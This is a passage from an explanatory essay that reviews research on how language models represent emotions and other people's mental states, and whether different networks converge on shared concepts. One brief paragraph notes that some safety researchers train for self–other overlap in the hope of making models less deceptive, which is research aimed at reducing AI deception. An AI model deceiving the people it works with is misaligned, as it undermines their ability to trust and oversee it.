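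Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for activity that represents a character's emotion continuously. They generated dialogues in which a character has one of 15 emotions and expresses it, hides it or talks about something else, then trained a single probe on all the dialogues to identify the emotion. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion, 76% when they hid it and 39% when they discussed a neutral topic. Guessing would have been right 6.7% of the time.

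Despite these scores, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues rather than a lasting emotional state. When they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The model could still represent a lasting emotion in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. It could also leave the information with earlier tokens and look it up when needed. For predicting text, looking up Anna's anger just before she speaks works as well as representing it all along.

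### What text prediction contributes

According to Anthropic, Claude's emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training affects when they become active. It made vectors such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Text prediction therefore seems to have produced the concepts, while later training changed which emotions the assistant tends to display.

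In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) provide evidence from smaller models that anyone can download. They collected about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts and sorted them into six basic emotions and a neutral category. They then trained probes on versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 from before and after instruction training. With seven categories, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

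| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-trained, text alone | Instruction-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

Probes could recover most of this information from models trained only to predict text. Zhang and Zhong conclude that instruction training sharpens the representation of emotion, but some of the apparent gain comes from the chat format. When the input was the text alone, the probes did slightly worse on the instruction-trained Llama models than on the pretrained ones.

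In the two models whose layers were compared, accuracy peaked halfway or three-quarters of the way through. The user's emotion also remained detectable for hundreds of tokens into the model's reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. A reply to an angry user is usually soothing throughout, so a probe may detect the anger from the reply itself. This result is therefore consistent with the failed search for a lasting emotion in Claude.

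The labels, which another Qwen model supplied, are a weakness. For example, the paper prints the text "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" with the label "sadness". The researchers also didn't steer the models with what the probes had found, so the results don't show that the models use this information. The evidence from Claude is much better on that point, but its steering experiments used a model that had already been through later training.

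### Self–other overlap and a person's values

Self–other overlap is the similarity between a model's activity when it processes text about itself and when it processes matching text about someone else. In Claude, the overlap depends on what researchers compare. Claude's activity for the assistant's frustration while the assistant is speaking overlaps strongly with its activity for the user's frustration while the user is speaking, but hardly at all with its activity for the user's frustration while the assistant is speaking.

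Some AI safety researchers train models to increase this overlap, hoping to make them less deceptive. Such training imposes the overlap, so it can't show whether prediction would have produced it. The overlap also can't be complete in a useful model, because the model has to distinguish whether it or someone else is supposed to act, as in Byrnes's tofu example.

The reuse claim also requires the model to have a self-model, and the evidence for one is mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, so it seems to have used information that an observer lacks. In another study, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it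 assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

These experiments on beliefs and emotions do not show whether a model represents a particular person's values. When researchers steered Claude, the preferences that changed were the assistant's own stated ones. Researchers could use probes and steering to look for a representation of Anna's liking for coffee, and check that steering it changes the model's predictions for her but not for her brother. The lookback experiments suggest that the model may store the preference with the words that describe her choices and retrieve it only when the text returns to Anna.

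## Whether different learners arrive at the same concept

To test the convergence claim, researchers compare the relations between concepts within each network. If frustration is closer to anger than to joy in both Claude and Llama, and comparisons among many other emotions also match, the two networks organise emotions alike. Researchers can't look for Claude's frustration direction in Llama, because networks of different designs often use vectors with different numbers of entries. Even two networks of the same design may store the same information along different directions if they start from different random weights.

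### Comparing networks with different axes

Suppose network A represents three emotions with two numbers each, and network B uses three numbers:

| Emotion | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Fear | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Joy | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |

We can calculate similarities between emotions within each network, but not between A's anger and B's anger. In A, the cosine similarity is 0.8 for anger and fear, 0 for fear and joy, and −0.6 for anger and joy. In B, the figures are 0.6, −0.36 and −0.6. The correlation between these two lists is 0.97, so the pattern of similarities is largely the same in both networks. Neuroscientists developed this method and call it representational similarity analysis.

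Three emotions are too few for a real test. A and B put the three pairs in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six. With 21 emotions there are 210 pairs, and close agreement is much less likely to happen by chance.

The comparison also can't detect a complete reversal, like the one in which Anna hates soup, because reversing the sign of every number in B would leave all its similarities the same. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more broadly that measures of this kind can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if every test story about frustration also involves waiting, two networks' similarities could match perfectly because both networks represent waiting.

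### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known general claim about convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a model of that world.

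"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger networks are more likely than smaller ones to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they used the vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and the language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached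 only 0.16 out of 1, which means that at most about 1.6 of the ten matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

Colour is one example of different learners arriving at much the same concept. Language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and statistics about which colours occur together in photographs produce roughly the same arrangement.

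*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learns to convert one text model's vectors into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both. In one example, the converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones, and the correct text was the closest match 99% of the time. But all of these models represent text, so the result doesn't show that learning through different senses produces the same representations.

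### How much of the agreement survives

The score depends heavily on how many items are compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 1,024 picture–caption pairs and got a score of 0.135. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only one other car to match, so that car is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

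In the large collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Models of the same kind therefore share a fine structure, but that structure differs between vision and language models. Agreement between the two kinds remained only when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, which tests broad categories.

The scores can also be too high for statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common measures rise with the number of entries in the vectors, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. If one network has 12 layers and the other has 30, there are 360 comparisons. If each has a 1% chance of scoring high by luck and they are independent, the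 chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or 97%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the comparisons are not independent and the real chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of layers.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pictures and captions so that they no longer match, repeat the whole analysis many times, and count only agreement that exceeds what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappears. Models still show agreement in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the correction reversed a trend for the LLaMA-1 models, from 0.68 to −0.85.

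Researchers disagree about whether the agreement keeps growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that the agreement levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it keeps growing if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both teams agree that image models and language models still match each other much less closely than two models of the same kind do.

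Almost none of this evidence concerns minds. The tests use photographs of things and places, whose broad categories are easy to see. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect two models to agree only as far as their data share information. A photograph of Anna in her kitchen shows the open tin but not what she hoped to find in it. The difference between frustration and disappointment is also a fine one, and image models and text models agree least on fine distinctions.

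### Emotions in different language models

Direct comparisons of emotions give higher figures, at least between language models. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, gave 12 models with one to eight billion parameters the same short passages about 21 emotional states, one of them neutral. The models came from six families, each with one version trained only to predict text and another also trained to follow instructions. The pattern of similarities among emotions was much the same across five of the families, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Instruction training made little difference, with correlations of 0.92 or more between the two versions of a model.

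The exception was the smallest model, the text-prediction version of Gemma-3 1B, which correlated at only about 0.20 with the others. Nearly all its vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and Jeong considers comparisons with such a model unreliable.

A shared division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could account for part of these figures. Suppose ten of the emotions are pleasant and 11 are unpleasant, and two models both rate any two emotions of the same kind as more alike than any mixed pair. Even if their similarity rankings are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation will be 0.75. Jeong's lowest figure is therefore no higher than we would expect from models that share only this division. The highest figure requires agreement on finer distinctions, but it comes from two generations of Llama, which have the same developer.

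Different models produce similar vectors when researchers use the same method on each, but the choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. Jeong compared vectors from a model reading passages with vectors from the same model writing stories, and the correlation was 0.09 for Mistral and 0.36 for Llama 3.1. Changing details of the writing procedure lowered it to 0.02 or 0.03.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the same method to repeat Anthropic's study of Claude on Gemma 2 27B, a model trained only to predict text. The main direction among its 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with how pleasant people rate the emotions, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The next direction correlated at 0.67 with arousal, almost the same as in Claude, but this result depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers,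 so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Claude wrote the stories used in both studies, so the results show that the two models organise Claude's descriptions of emotion similarly, which is weaker evidence than finding the same structure in independent material.

### Faces, videos and brains

Comparing words with pictures is a harder test, because a smile and the word "happy" look nothing alike. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models that accept both text and images. They used three sets of stories, two sets of real faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes.

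The similarities among emotions had a median correlation of 0.95 between different models tested on examples from the same source, but only 0.66 within a single model tested on examples from different sources. One collection of faces, for example, led all three models to place disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. The test examples can therefore change a model's apparent concept of emotion more than its design does.

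Within each model, the vectors for the same emotion from stories and from images were only slightly similar, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.31. Xing and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would align the story vectors with the image vectors for five of the six emotions, and applied it to the sixth. For most of the image sources, the sixth emotion's two vectors then had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53, better than chance in all 27 comparisons. For one collection of faces, the cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21.

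Steering gave stronger evidence. When the researchers added a vector from stories about anger to the model's activity for a photograph of a face, the model became more likely to call the face angry. A vector from angry faces had a similar effect, although the two vectors point in quite different directions. The researchers could also transfer emotion vectors from one model to another with a mapping learned from ordinary photographs, without using the six emotion vectors or their labels to learn it.

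Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, extended the comparison to people. They repeatedly asked two models to pick the odd one out of three videos, drawn from a set of 2,180 short emotional videos. Llama 3.1 received written descriptions, while Qwen2-VL received the videos themselves. The researchers used millions of answers to work out how each model arranged the videos, and used existing ratings of the videos to do the same for people. All the arrangements contained a group of intense negative emotions, such as those evoked by car crashes and horror scenes. Groups for erotic content and for achievement appeared in the video model and in people's ratings of emotion categories, but not in the text model.

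The researchers then compared these arrangements with brain scans of five people watching the videos. The video model matched the scans better than the text model or even the human ratings did. Du and colleagues conclude that a model needs sensory experience to represent emotions as the brain does. But the text model may have had less information, because a written description leaves out much of what happens in a video. Some of the regions where the video model did best are visual areas, which it might match because it represents how the videos look. The scans also reflect the viewers' own feelings, as well as any they attributed to the people on screen.

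Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, report a similar result for still images. Machine vision systems, which have no bodily states, could predict most of the variation in how people feel about what they see. This makes it less likely that a learner needs a body to learn what moves people. However, knowing that a sunset pleases viewers is different from knowing that a particular person, such as Anna, is pleased.

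### What the learners have in common

Learners can also agree because they learned from the same source, like the ten networks that learned "frustrated" from the same annotators. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, which already contain words such as "jealous" and "disappointed" and many examples of their use. Models that accept images learn from text too, and the people who rate emotions learned the words from other people. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, which could produce agreement even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

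A learner can pick up some of the structure while learning very little about people. As Hollowell recounts, Charles Osgood and colleagues found in the 1950s that good versus bad is the leading dimension in how people judge the meanings of words. Researchers later recovered the same dimension from simple word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. These embeddings don't represent characters or what they want, so agreement about pleasantness can't show that a learner has a concept of other people's emotions.

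Hollowell measured how much of Gemma's structure was already present in the vectors it assigns to tokens before processing any context. The correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48, and many related emotions were close together. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, and rose to 0.67 as the model processed the stories. Arousal is therefore better evidence of inference from the events, although it was also the less stable result.

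Comparing languages is one way to separate the world's influence on concepts from that of words. *From Text to Thought* describes a method that looks for words covering two concepts, such as English "funny" (humorous and odd) and Russian "ruka" (arm and hand). Speakers tend to use one word for concepts they find similar, so researchers can use these words to map how close emotions are in each language. According to *Discovering the structure and organization of a free Cantonese emotion-label word association*, a study of 2,474 languages suggested that language can make emotional meaning and experience distinctive.

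Some concepts may still be central in many languages. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, combined data from multiple languages and found that "good", "want", "bad" and "love" had especially many connections to other emotions. The central position of "want" suggests that people closely connect emotions with values. But the combined network can't show that each language has the same central concepts.

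If emotion concepts vary between languages, a model trained only on Cantonese text might organise emotions differently from one trained only on English. Researchers could train both and compare them. Agreement between them would be better evidence of convergence than agreement between Llama and Mistral, though translated books and films would still connect the Cantonese and English data.

### Whether the right concept depends on the observer

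A philosophical objection is that there may be no single concept for learners to converge on. Every description leaves something out, and what an observer can leave out depends on what they want to know. A supermarket deciding how much coffee to stock needs to know how many people will buy some, while Anna's flatmate needs to know whether she is frustrated or just tired. A learner with other interests, or one that observed people over centuries instead of minutes, might have no use for the concept of frustration. On this view, today's networks learn similar concepts because they are trained on what people chose to photograph and write about.

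John Wentworth's work on natural latents suggests the reply that once an observer has chosen a question to suit its purposes, the world determines which information answers it. For example, any observer who wants to predict how a gas will behave a short time from now needs only a few quantities, such as its energy and volume, because collisions between molecules soon make other details useless. Likewise, learners that predict what Anna will order in many different places may all need to represent her preferences.

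The reply works less well for people than for gases, because a person retains more of their past than a gas does, and a few variables may not summarise it. Even if they do, the reply supports convergence only among learners that predict the same kind of thing. Huh and colleagues similarly limit their argument to systems that do well on many tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that languages, images and sounds share a common structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation for relying on implausible metaphysics.

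### Training without the words

To find out whether agreement comes from human vocabulary, researchers would have to remove that vocabulary from the networks' training data, not only from the test. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) removed it only from the test, comparing descriptions that contained emotional keywords with clinical descriptions that didn't. In an instruction-trained Llama 8B, descriptions of the same emotion had an average similarity of 0.89 across the two kinds of text, compared with 0.78 for different emotions. In the version trained only to predict text, the figures were 0.96 and 0.95. These results are tentative because there were only four descriptions of each kind. Even a clear positive result wouldn't show whether the model had first learned the concept from emotional words.

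A better experiment would train three networks: one on silent video of people's everyday lives, one on ordinary text, and one on plain accounts of what people did, with every passage about wants, beliefs or feelings removed. Removing single words would not be enough, because "she was so … that she cried" still shows that the missing word is a feeling. Researchers would then show all three networks the same new events, as video or as text, and compare how the networks group those events.

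Researchers would also need a control network trained on scrambled behaviour, in which people's reactions no longer follow from what happened to them. If the networks trained without mental-state words group running out of coffee with missing a bus, and separate both from a bereavement, more reliably than the control does, then predicting behaviour is enough to produce part of the emotion concept. If they distinguish only pleasant from unpleasant events, the finer distinctions probably come from language or from information missing from their data.

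Nearly all the existing comparisons concern emotions, so values need a separate test, in which the items compared would be people instead of emotions. Each network would observe the choices of Anna, her brother and many others, and researchers would check whether the networks represent the same people as wanting similar things. If natural latents explain why learners converge, agreement between networks should be higher in this test than in the one for emotions.
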